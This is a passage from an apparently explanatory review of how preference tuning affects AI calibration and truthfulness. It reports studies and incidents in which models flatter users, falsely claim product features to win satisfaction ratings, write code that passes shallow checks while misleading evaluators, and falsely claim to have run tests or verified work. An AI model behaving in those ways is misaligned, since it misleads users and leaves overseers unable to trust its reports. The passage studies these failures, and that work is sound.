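| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 10.3 → 24.5 |

All six models became more accurate but less well calibrated. The chat format accounts for only about 3 of the 16 points of added error. The models were also 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user, depending on how the researchers asked. Sycophancy alone would have the opposite effect. Pasting a model's answer back in as the user's own suggestion, then asking how likely it is to be right, should therefore give a more realistic estimate.

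These comparisons cover all of post-training, so they don't show what the preference stage did. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the stages for one model, Mistral 7B. The base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, whose calibration was significantly off. The paper attributes this to DPO's loss not being "proper", unlike the loss used in next-word prediction, which a model minimises by giving its true probabilities. SFT can also harm calibration. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction tuning made models overconfident whichever dataset the developers had used. In Huang and colleagues' test of Tülu 3, the share of confident answers that were wrong doubled at the SFT stage.

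Leng and colleagues state that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but their own table shows that Llama 3 8B's calibration error fell in 9 of 12 tests. On grade-school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, it fell from 43.7 to 25.7 points. Accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%, while the figures imply that the model's stated confidence stayed near 100%. That confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.51 before PPO and 0.52 after on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

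One of their remedies changes the reward whenever a prompt asks for a confidence score:

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, $\Delta$ is a running average of recent rewards, $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2. If the model states 90% confidence, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8, and one that scores a point below average loses 0.8. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3 8B's calibration error was 4.6 points with this method, compared with 17.3 with ordinary PPO, and its accuracy was slightly higher. The model kept most of ordinary PPO's gain in helpfulness, scoring 7.87 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 8.00 after ordinary PPO and 7.34 after SFT.

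The model's stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones little better than before (0.584 against 0.582 on the same scale). The model had mostly learned to state lower confidence in all its answers. That is an improvement for a reader who accepts every answer without question, but it gives little help in deciding which answers to check. The remedy also treats an above-average reward as a sign that an answer is correct, so the reward model's errors carry over.

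*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard training will keep damaging calibration because developers optimise for accuracy and generally don't measure calibration.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

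OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to make better use of memory of earlier conversations and of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers.

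A made-up case shows how that can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.3 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal and 0.5 points lower on user ratings. If the ratings have half the weight of the main signal, the frank answer wins by 0.05. With the same scores but equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, and it changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the problem the ratings caused.

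Before launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no one specifically flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks included no test for it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

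The A/B test was a poor way to catch this fault. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so an updated model that had learned to please people would do well on it. Because the training reward and the test result both depended on whether users liked the answers, agreement between them was weak evidence of quality.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In comments quoted in the blog post *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, an InstructGPT co-author who had since left OpenAI, called any use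 of thumbs-up data "risky" because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and consider letting volunteers try some updates early. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to stop a release.

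The case is mainly about tone. OpenAI published no count of false statements before and after the update, so the case doesn't show whether factual accuracy fell. Researchers can measure changes in accuracy more easily in a controlled setting, such as a simulated shop.

### How much better raters would help

Raters might reward accuracy more reliably if they had training, more time, good sources and clear instructions to check facts. Hosking and colleagues' experiment partly supports this. The researchers found errors in nearly five times as many ordinary answers as the crowdworkers did, and in eleven times as many assertive ones. But the crowdworkers already had instructions to look things up, so instructions and access to sources weren't enough. Time, expertise or motivation must explain most of the difference. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis, so they weren't neutral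 judges. They recommend using a trained, well-paid group of raters but didn't test one.

A cheaper step is to have raters check for specific errors before giving an overall score. When crowdworkers did this, their overall scores tracked almost every kind of error more closely. A checklist makes raters give more weight to the errors they find, but it can't correct for errors they miss.

Sharma and colleagues estimated how much a perfect judge could gain. They sampled 4,096 replies per misconception from a model told to deceive, and used different judges to pick the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model picked a reply that failed to correct the user about 75% of the time. A hypothetical judge that always chose a truthful reply when there was one would pick an uncorrecting reply about 25% of the time. Adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input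 also helped, but much less than a perfect judge would. These are extreme conditions, so the 50-point difference is closer to an upper limit than to what better raters would achieve in ordinary training.

When AI judges replace human raters, the judge's instructions can still reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including empathy and supportiveness. They trained the small model Llama 3.2 3B with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the value raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points, a modest effect given that the values were chosen for their likely link to sycophancy. Randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. Putting a matching user profile just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate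 agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models without any change in training.

More accurate labels can also fail if the model can't learn what made the preferred answers accurate. This happened in *FLAME*'s pilot experiment, where the preferred biographies were written with Wikipedia's help.

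## A shopping assistant trained on customer satisfaction

In a simulated online shop called Marketplace, the customers who judged the assistant had no way to check what it told them, whereas the crowdworkers who missed so many errors could look things up. Training on the customers' judgements raised satisfaction but also made the assistant far more likely to claim that a product had a feature it lacked.

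### How the shop works

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the shop and trained its assistants in *RLHS*. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) then measured what those assistants claimed. In each scenario, a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and often wants the cheapest one. The shop offers three options. The assistant's prompt lists eight features for each, some as "not specified", while the customer sees at most the prices.

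The feedback used in training came from Llama 3.1 70B, a larger open model, rather than from people. The model played a customer who talked to two shops' chatbots, decided what to buy and judged which shop's service was more satisfactory. The customer made this judgment before finding out whether the product had the feature. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to tune Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with PPO or DPO.

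They also gave ten of the training scenarios to people, 30 per scenario, and the majority chose the same shop as the simulated customer in all ten. That is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten would not be surprising even if the true match rate were 75%.

Liang and colleagues measured satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5, reserving 5 for "clear, accurate" information and 1 for misleading answers. But a customer with no product list can only judge whether an answer sounds accurate. The assistant's prompt was to help customers decide rather than push a sale, so the change in its behaviour came from the training.

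### What the assistant claimed

For the test, Liang and colleagues took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and made three versions of its entry in the assistant's prompt. The feature the customer wanted was present, absent or not specified. A language model then classified what the assistant said about it. The results for Llama 3 8B, before and after preference tuning, were:

| Feature, according to the prompt | Assistant claimed it was present | Assistant was uncertain | Assistant claimed it was absent |
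|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

If the three versions count equally, the share of correct answers fell from 71% to 44%. The assistant got better at confirming features that were there, but only because it now said yes to nearly everything. Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way. Its share of yes answers rose from 22.3% to 79.1% when the feature was not specified and from 18.8% to 70.9% when it was absent.

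These false claims are closed-domain hallucinations. In one scenario, the customer needs a microwave with a quick-start button. The prompt lists the button for two of the three microwaves but doesn't specify whether the cheapest, at $377, has one. Before training, the assistant said that this was unclear. After training, it said that all three had the button and recommended the cheapest.

Training increased false claims by 64 percentage points when the assistant didn't know whether a product had a feature, and by 56 points when it had been told the feature was absent. Liang and colleagues conclude that the increase was larger when the assistant didn't know, which is also true in odds, the measure they tested. But the relative increase was larger when the assistant had been told the feature was absent. False claims became nearly six times as common in that case, compared with about four times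 when it didn't know.

### Not knowing and not reporting

An assistant that wrongly promises a quick-start button may have misread its product list, or it may have read the list correctly and given an answer that doesn't match it. More knowledge could fix only the first fault.

To tell them apart, the researchers asked the model directly whether the product had the feature, with 1 for yes and 2 for no. They took the probability it gave to "yes" as its internal belief, $p$. The claim it made to the customer is $y$, which is 1 if it said that the feature was present and 0 otherwise. Their Bullshit Index measures how loosely the two are connected:

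$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average belief when the model claimed the feature was present, and $\mu_0$ is the average when it didn't. $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of positive claims. The name comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for its truth.

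Suppose a model gives each of five products a 0.9 probability of having the feature and each of another five a probability of 0.1. If it claims the feature for the first five only, $r$ is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims the feature for four of the other five, then $\mu_1$ is 0.544, $\mu_0$ is 0.1, $\sigma_p$ is 0.4 and $q$ is 0.9. That makes $r$ about 0.33 and the index 0.67, although the model's beliefs haven't changed.

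Preference tuning raised the index by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. The researchers also used Cramér's V to measure how closely claims followed the product list. Cramér's V ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and it fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after tuning.

According to the project page for *Machine Bullshit*, the AI "becomes uncommitted to reporting" the truth, rather than confused about it. Cramér's V can't prove this alone because it leaves out beliefs, and neither can the index, which would also rise if training had scrambled the model's beliefs but the model still reported them. The better evidence is that the tuned model often claimed a product had a feature while giving it a low probability when asked directly, so it had largely stopped reporting what it still represented. A search tool wouldn't help much with that, because the right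 answer was already in the prompt.

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) found a similar split after supervised fine-tuning without preference judgements. The tuned models became worse at flagging questions they couldn't answer, but a simple classifier reading their internal activations could still separate those questions from ones they could answer. A little further training restored much of the models' ability to flag unanswerable questions.

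The belief question used in the shop is cruder than that because it allows only yes or no, so a model that correctly treats a feature as unspecified can't say so. Answers to such questions can also repeat earlier text. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) guards against this by asking the same model again in a fresh context, without the earlier instructions and reasoning. For the shop, that would mean keeping the product list and removing the conversation with the customer.

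A model that always says the opposite of what it believes scores 0 on the index, the same as an honest model, so the sign of $r$ matters too. The index is undefined for a model that says yes to everything.

Liang and colleagues also report scores of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on a different test of whether the models disclosed a product's known drawbacks. All the drawbacks were real, so the models' beliefs presumably varied little, and a correlation with something that hardly varies tends to be weak however honest the model is. The correlations printed beside those scores also don't fit the formula and seem to be ten times too large.

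### Satisfaction before and after the purchase

Liang and colleagues compared customer satisfaction to what they call true utility. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If a customer needs 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores 0.77.

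After PPO, simulated customers rated Llama 2 7B 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 4.9 out of 5. Their average utility was −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. DPO lowered utility less, to −0.51, with nearly the same rating.

The proposed remedy is to ask for feedback later. In hindsight simulation, the customer makes a choice, a model simulates what happens next, and the customer then says which shop was better. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant said about the product, so a false promise may still persuade the customer to buy, but it no longer leads them to rate that shop higher.

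With this feedback, PPO produced a utility of 0.18 and a rating of 0.41, or about 3.8 out of 5. Simulating the outcomes with the small assistant itself instead of the 70B model worked nearly as well, with a utility of 0.12.

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B, both trained with DPO, with 200 people. Participants received a product requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

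| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before finding out (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after finding out (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who trains on user ratings. People were almost equally happy with the two assistants at the moment when a product would normally ask for a rating, so the ratings didn't reveal which one had misled them. This also means that honesty barely reduced satisfaction. The study didn't include the untuned model, though, so we can't tell how much either kind of training changed people's ratings.

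Hindsight feedback corrects only errors that the consequences expose. In one scenario, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained on hindsight feedback said that the $950 one was the only match. The customer bought it, got adjustable racks and had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight, in which the customer learns only about the product they bought. Showing the customer every product's features would expose the false claim, but real shoppers rarely see them all. The method also helps less with biographies, because a wrong date may never have a consequence that the reader notices.

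*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) addresses the problem with reputation penalties for AI agents, which a marketplace operator could set without retraining any model.

### How much the shop exaggerates

Both models are small and old, and their conversations before the experiment suggest they had already been tuned for chat. If they had, the experiment measured the effect of adding a narrow round of preference tuning to a general one. A commercial assistant trains on many kinds of task, and some of its raters can check the facts. The shopping assistant was trained on one kind of answer, rated by customers who could check nothing, so the 56-point rise in false claims is a poor guide to what ordinary preference tuning does.

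The effect was much weaker outside the shopping task. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot hallucinated answers, the training lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 57% to 50% on question answering and from 58% to 51% on summaries. Guessing would score about 50%, so accuracy had little room to fall. The model's average on the four hallucination tests in TrustLLM, another benchmark, fell from 44% to 43%.

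*Machine Bullshit* also used a model to count four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. All four became more common in the shop. When 1,200 people looked for the same faults in 30 answers, they barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

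The model judge matched the majority of these people in 70% to 90% of cases, but chance agreement inflates such figures when one label is much more common than the other. For weasel words, the judge agreed with the majority 83% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.21. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found the same problem with all 21 model judges they tested. On MT-Bench, correcting for chance lowered agreement by 33 to 41 points.

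This disagreement casts doubt on the finding that paltering became the most harmful of the four. Paltering was associated with a drop of 0.89 in the customer's utility after training, compared with 0.49 before. The disagreement matters less for the table of feature claims, because it takes little judgement to decide whether an assistant said that a microwave has a quick-start button. Hallucination counts can still miss paltering. In one example, where a claim-by-claim check might find nothing false, the tuned assistant recommended a $268 vacuum cleaner as the cheapest that "may meet" the need for a HEPA filter. It called a $302 model "also a great option" without mentioning that this model definitely had the filter.

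Some critics object to the word "bullshit", though the choice of word doesn't change the counts of false claims. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* argues that Frankfurt's concept applies only to agents that can know things, and that language models can't. *The Polite Liar* (2025) defends the term as a technical label for indifference to truth.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran the closest independent test and found a far smaller effect. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B write sales pitches for real Amazon products, let simulated customers choose between pairs of pitches, and trained each model on the winners. Misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to at most 2.60% of pitches for Llama and from 0.91% to at most 1.43% for Qwen. The abstract describes the Llama result as a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but that is about three extra pitches in a test of 1,024 products, which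 could easily be chance. People preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

The two set-ups probably explain much of the difference. El and Zou told their models to stay truthful, and few pitches contained misrepresentations that customers could reward. In the shop, the untrained assistant already made false promises in 12% to 21% of the relevant cases. Each customer also had one essential requirement, so falsely saying that a product met it could decide the sale.

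Newer models can mislead in a sales role without any such training. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), five models bargained with private information, and all scored below the midpoint of an honesty scale. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rarely flagged outright lies but often flagged misleading statements or withheld useful facts. A second judge, GLM 5.2, flagged outright lies more often. But hiding one's lowest price is normal in bargaining, and the test doesn't show how much preference tuning contributed.

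*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a benchmark better suited to finding out. It first verifies that an agent knows the relevant fact, then gives it a business incentive to mislead the customer without telling it to lie. Running it on one model's checkpoints before and after preference tuning would show whether ordinary training also leads a model to misreport what it knows.

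## Coding assistants: invented packages, false reports and code that only looks right

Programmers can check much of what a coding assistant produces by running it, whereas customers in the simulated shop couldn't check what the assistant told them before they bought. Accuracy should therefore be easier to reward in code than in chat, but only for the parts of an answer that a machine checks, and only to the extent that the check catches errors.

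A coding assistant hallucinates when it refers to something that doesn't exist, such as a package (published code that programmers can reuse), a function inside a real package, or an option for a command. It also hallucinates when it makes a false statement about its own work, such as reporting that all the tests passed when it never ran them. Presenting a faulty program as correct is also a false claim, although a bug alone is not a hallucination.

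### What a machine checks and what a reader judges

| Error | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Invented function | The compiler, or a crash when that line runs |
| Invented package | A failed installation, unless somebody has registered the name |
| Wrong result | A test that covers the case |
| False comment or explanation | A reader who compares it with the code |
| False claim that the tests passed | The log of commands the assistant ran |

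The first three checks take almost no effort to repeat, so developers can build them into verifiable-reward training. They still miss some errors, because a call to an invented function in a rarely used branch may not cause a crash for months, and some programs silently ignore options they don't recognise.

A false comment, explanation or report of work done doesn't cause an error when the code runs. Unless the developer builds a separate check for these, raters judge them by impression, much as they would judge a biography. Rewarding the model for passing tests doesn't help either, because a program can pass every test while the message that comes with it is false.

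### Invented packages

Invented package names are the easiest of these errors to count, because public registries list every real package. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models. Half of the prompts were questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers looked for installation commands in the output, asked each model which packages its code and the original task required, and compared the names with the PyPI and npm registries.

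Of 2.23 million package references, 19.7% were to packages that didn't exist. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, averaged 5.2%, and the open models averaged 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate overall, at 3.59%, and the lowest rate among the open models was 13.63%.

That gap can't be credited to preference tuning, because the GPT models had been through RLHF but also differed from the open models in pretraining and probably in size, and the researchers ran the open models in a compressed form. The comparison does show that usefulness and accuracy can go together. Models that invented fewer packages tended to score higher on tests of code quality and drew on a smaller set of well-known packages.

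Many of the invented names recurred. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and repeated each one ten times. 43% of the names came back every time, and 39% never did. As in the shop, models often did better when asked directly than in their original output. Three of the four models the researchers examined closely could tell real packages from invented ones more than 75% of the time.

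The researchers then tried to stop models from inventing package names. They took the package lists that the models had produced, deleted the invented names and fine-tuned two models on the rest. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems with tests.

| | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented packages | 16.1% → 2.7% | 26.3% → 10.3% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 51.4% → 25.3% | 19.6% → 16.4% |

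Supervised fine-tuning, which involved no preference judgements, made DeepSeek Coder far more accurate about packages but halved its ability to write working programs. The training answers were lists of packages rather than programs, so the training may have shifted the model away from writing code rather than revealed a trade-off between accuracy and helpfulness. Adding the names of relevant real packages to the prompt lowered the rates of invented packages to 12.2% and 13.4% without changing the models.

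### Package rates in 2026

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries that November.

| Model | Package references that were invented | Answers with an invented package | No usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
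| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate in one column and the best in the next, because it produced no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts. About 3.1% of its answers with code contained an invented package. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, which may have affected both figures.

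None of the five had a lower rate than GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% from two years earlier, although models had become much better at programming. This is the clearest sign in the coding literature that usefulness can improve a lot while one kind of false statement stays about as common. The comparison across years is loose, though. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their package names by asking the models, whereas Churilov took them from installation commands and import statements. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates look too low.

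Measured rates of invented packages depend heavily on the counting rules. Churilov's rates fell by about a fifth when he switched from old package lists to the live registries and stopped counting correct import names as errors. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that eight models, some with under 2 billion parameters, invented 24.7% of their Python packages on average. Counting modules that come with Python as inventions would have raised the figure to 32.3%. Small models still do badly without a lookup tool; retrieval cut the average from 24.7% to 11.5%.

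The five larger models were also working without tools. When a coding agent tries to install an invented package, the installation will usually fail, and the agent can correct itself. But if an attacker has registered the invented name, a trick known as slopsquatting, the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code. Of 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, 25 had become the names of real packages about six months later, and at least one of those packages had carried malware.

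Neither Churilov nor Spracklen tested whether preference tuning raises or lowers these rates, and nobody appears to have measured them in one model before and after preference tuning. Churilov mentions differences in post-training as a possible reason Haiku did better than the larger Sonnet, but could not test this. All five models invented the same 104 names, which suggests a shared cause, such as web pages that call a package by an informal name. Researchers could test the effect of preference tuning directly on the saved checkpoints of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.

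### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

People can check whether a package exists by looking it up in a registry, but to check whether a whole program is correct, they often have to read it and try a few inputs. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judge whether a model's output is correct, before and after the model was trained on a reward meant to reflect human approval, on one programming task and one reading task.

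In the reading task, Llama 2 7B answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and arguing for its choice. The researchers first trained it with SFT on human examples, then with PPO against one of two reward models. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes.

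In the programming task, DeepSeek Coder 7B wrote Python solutions to difficult problems, each with 34 tests on average. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they looked at how people check programs. In a pilot, evaluators mostly wrote two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators' verdicts.

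Strictly speaking, that isn't preference tuning. It is a verifiable reward with a very weak check, standing in for hurried raters.

The final judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model they were judging. Each task used 250 questions.

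| | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers evaluators approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Answers that were correct | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Mistaken verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

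The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. In the first column, the readers ended up doing worse than chance.

The figures also reveal where the extra approvals went. Let $A$ be the share of answers that evaluators approved, $E$ the share of mistaken verdicts, $C$ the share of correct answers and $W$ the share that were wrong but approved. A mistaken verdict is either an approved wrong answer or a rejected right one, so

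$$A + E = 2W + C$$

If $C$ stayed the same, $W$ rose by half the combined rise in $A$ and $E$. For programming, $W$ rose by (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14 points, so nearly every additional approval went to a faulty program. For the reading model in the first column, $W$ rose by 10.8 points while approvals rose by only 6.0, so the readers must also have rejected more right answers than before.

A developer who tracked only approval would have recorded an improvement in all three cases. The evaluators were no less careful with programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Approval had become a worse measure of accuracy because training had pushed the model towards whatever produces approval. The same problem undermined the A/B test of GPT-4o in April 2025.

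In programming, this seems to have happened because training favoured programs that pass easy tests, and evaluators relied on easy tests. In the published examples, the trained model's faulty programs passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the earlier model's usually failed the first one. The trained model's faulty programs were also more tangled, with fewer helper functions, so evaluators found it harder to spot mistakes by reading. One of these programs passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt.

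Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on the right answer or the full set of tests. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers increased much less. This supports their explanation that the damage comes from a mismatch between the reward and correctness rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Errors in the reading experiment

The reading results should carry much less weight. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that both reward models scored arguments about a story without receiving its text. The model being trained received only about the first 480 tokens of each story. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

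Under those conditions, a model can only learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, let it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both it and the reward model. With the Arena reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. So an ordinary preference reward improved accuracy here once the model had the full text and the reward model could compare the answer with it.

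Wen's first author told them that hiding the passage was deliberate, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. But those judges had other help working out who was right, and the paper doesn't mention the choice.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would find the corrected model's remaining errors harder to catch. Even if they did, they could still approve fewer wrong answers overall. Suppose evaluators approved 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% after, as in the original study, while wrong answers fell from 51% to 28% of all answers. The share of answers that were both wrong and approved would drop from about 24% to 20%.

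The programming result is more reliable because its reward came from running the code. However, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited each solution to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators struggled to read. Nobody has published a corrected rerun. For now, the result is decent evidence that training against a shallow check produces code that passes shallow checks, but weak evidence about how often this happens in commercial assistants, whose developers can run much larger sets of tests.

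### False reports of work done

Coding assistants increasingly work as agents that edit files and run commands over many steps, then write a summary, which may be all the user reads. A rater will probably prefer the summary "I ran the test suite and everything passes" to "I couldn't run the tests", but can't tell whether the first is true without opening the log.

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code even though it had no tool to do so. In one conversation, it said it had run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users questioned such claims, the model tended to defend them by inventing more details.

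Some developers now measure this before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether a model's final message on a coding task misrepresents what happened, for example by falsely claiming that the model completed an action, had access to a tool, verified its work or still has work running in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, where the model needed to search but the search tool was broken, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

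OpenAI picked coding tasks likely to provoke dishonest reports and left out the instructions its products normally include to discourage them, so the test overstates how often users will meet the problem. The improvement might also be smaller outside the test. OpenAI advises reading its alignment results alongside its findings on signs that a model recognises when it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

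These false reports are closed-domain hallucinations, because the agent has access to a log of its actions when it writes the summary. A program can check for them by searching that log for the test command and its result.

No one yet knows whether preference tuning causes such reports. It could plausibly do so if raters reward reassuring summaries, but rewarding the agent for finishing the task could have the same effect if nothing penalises it for misreporting how it did so. Neither Transluce nor OpenAI compared a model before and after preference tuning. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so we can't attribute the fourfold difference to any one of them.

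### Training on accepted suggestions

Companies that make coding tools can collect preference data that chat developers lack, by recording whether programmers accept each code suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, who work at the code-editor company Cursor, describe how it uses these decisions to train Tab, the model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor releases new versions frequently throughout the day, so each version is trained on reactions to a very recent one. According to the news post *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, the company extended the method in March 2026 to Composer, its coding agent, with a cycle of about five hours.

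Cursor reports that the retrained Tab makes 21% fewer suggestions and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Tab mainly stopped making suggestions that users would have rejected. If users accepted 30% of suggestions before the retraining, for example, the number of rejected suggestions would have fallen by about 30%.

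A simple reward would teach a coding assistant to hold back when it is unsure. Suppose the model gains 3 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 1 for a rejected one and gets 0 for showing nothing. Its expected score for making a suggestion is then positive only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Plain comparisons between two answers don't teach the model to hold back, because one of the two is always preferred.

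But the model's uncertainty is about whether the programmer will press the Tab key, and Cursor's two figures don't include how often the accepted code was correct. Programmers usually decide within a second or two, before running anything. A call to a function that doesn't exist can look natural at that moment, so the model would get full credit for it. A short, obvious completion is also easier to accept than a longer one that would have saved more work.

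The hindsight feedback used in the simulated shop suggests a better signal. A code editor could record whether the accepted code compiled, passed the project's tests and was still there the next day. Compiling the code would expose many invented functions, but all three checks would miss a misleading comment unless somebody read it closely.

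## Rewards for right answers and the incentive to guess

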